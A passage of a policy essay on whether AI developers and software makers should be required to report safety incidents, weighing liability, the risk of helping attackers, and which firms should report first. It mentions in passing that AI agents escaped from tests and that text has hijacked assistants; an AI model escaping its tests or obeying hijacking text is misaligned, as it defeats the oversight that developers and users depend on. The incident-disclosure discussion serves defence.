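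Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often took weeks or months to reveal that their agents had escaped from tests, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found out. At its November 2026 meeting, the task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it defines these mainly in terms of grave harm, so a near miss would probably not count.

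Companies' main objection to sharing warnings is liability. A report could give customers evidence for a lawsuit or lead a regulator to open an investigation. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 legally protects companies that share threat information. Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the law expires on 11 December 2026 and that 35 industry groups have asked Congress to renew it for ten years. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that the administration's approach to AI risks relies heavily on the cooperation this law makes possible.

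A new federal council for sharing threat information has a similar problem. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the council's charter omits the liability protection that members of its predecessor had. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, argues that companies relied on that protection to speak candidly.

Liability is a good reason to protect a company's breach report, but not to excuse the carelessness that led to the breach. A law could stop customers from using the report as evidence while still letting them sue over that carelessness. If the law also excused the carelessness, a negligent company could escape responsibility by reporting promptly.

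The other main objection is that reports could help attackers. This is a serious concern while a flaw has no fix, especially if the report includes the exact text that hijacked an assistant. Even detection advice carries some risk, since an attacker can read Microsoft's list of suspicious terms and avoid them. Reporting confidentially to the supplier and other firms at risk, then publishing once a fix exists, would deal with most of these risks. Some firms will still be slow to install the fix. The mining campaign was still infecting new servers in October, six months after LiteLLM had fixed the flaw that the attackers probably used. But the attackers had begun scanning widely for targets in May, before Microsoft published anything, so keeping quiet would mainly have left defenders uninformed.

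A reporting duty would work best if it started with model suppliers and the makers of widely used software such as gateways. There are relatively few of them, they can handle the paperwork, and one report could warn thousands of customers. Small firms that only use AI have less to report and often lack the logs to explain what happened. Requiring detailed reports from them from the start would probably produce many vague accounts, and some firms might decide it was safer not to look for attacks.
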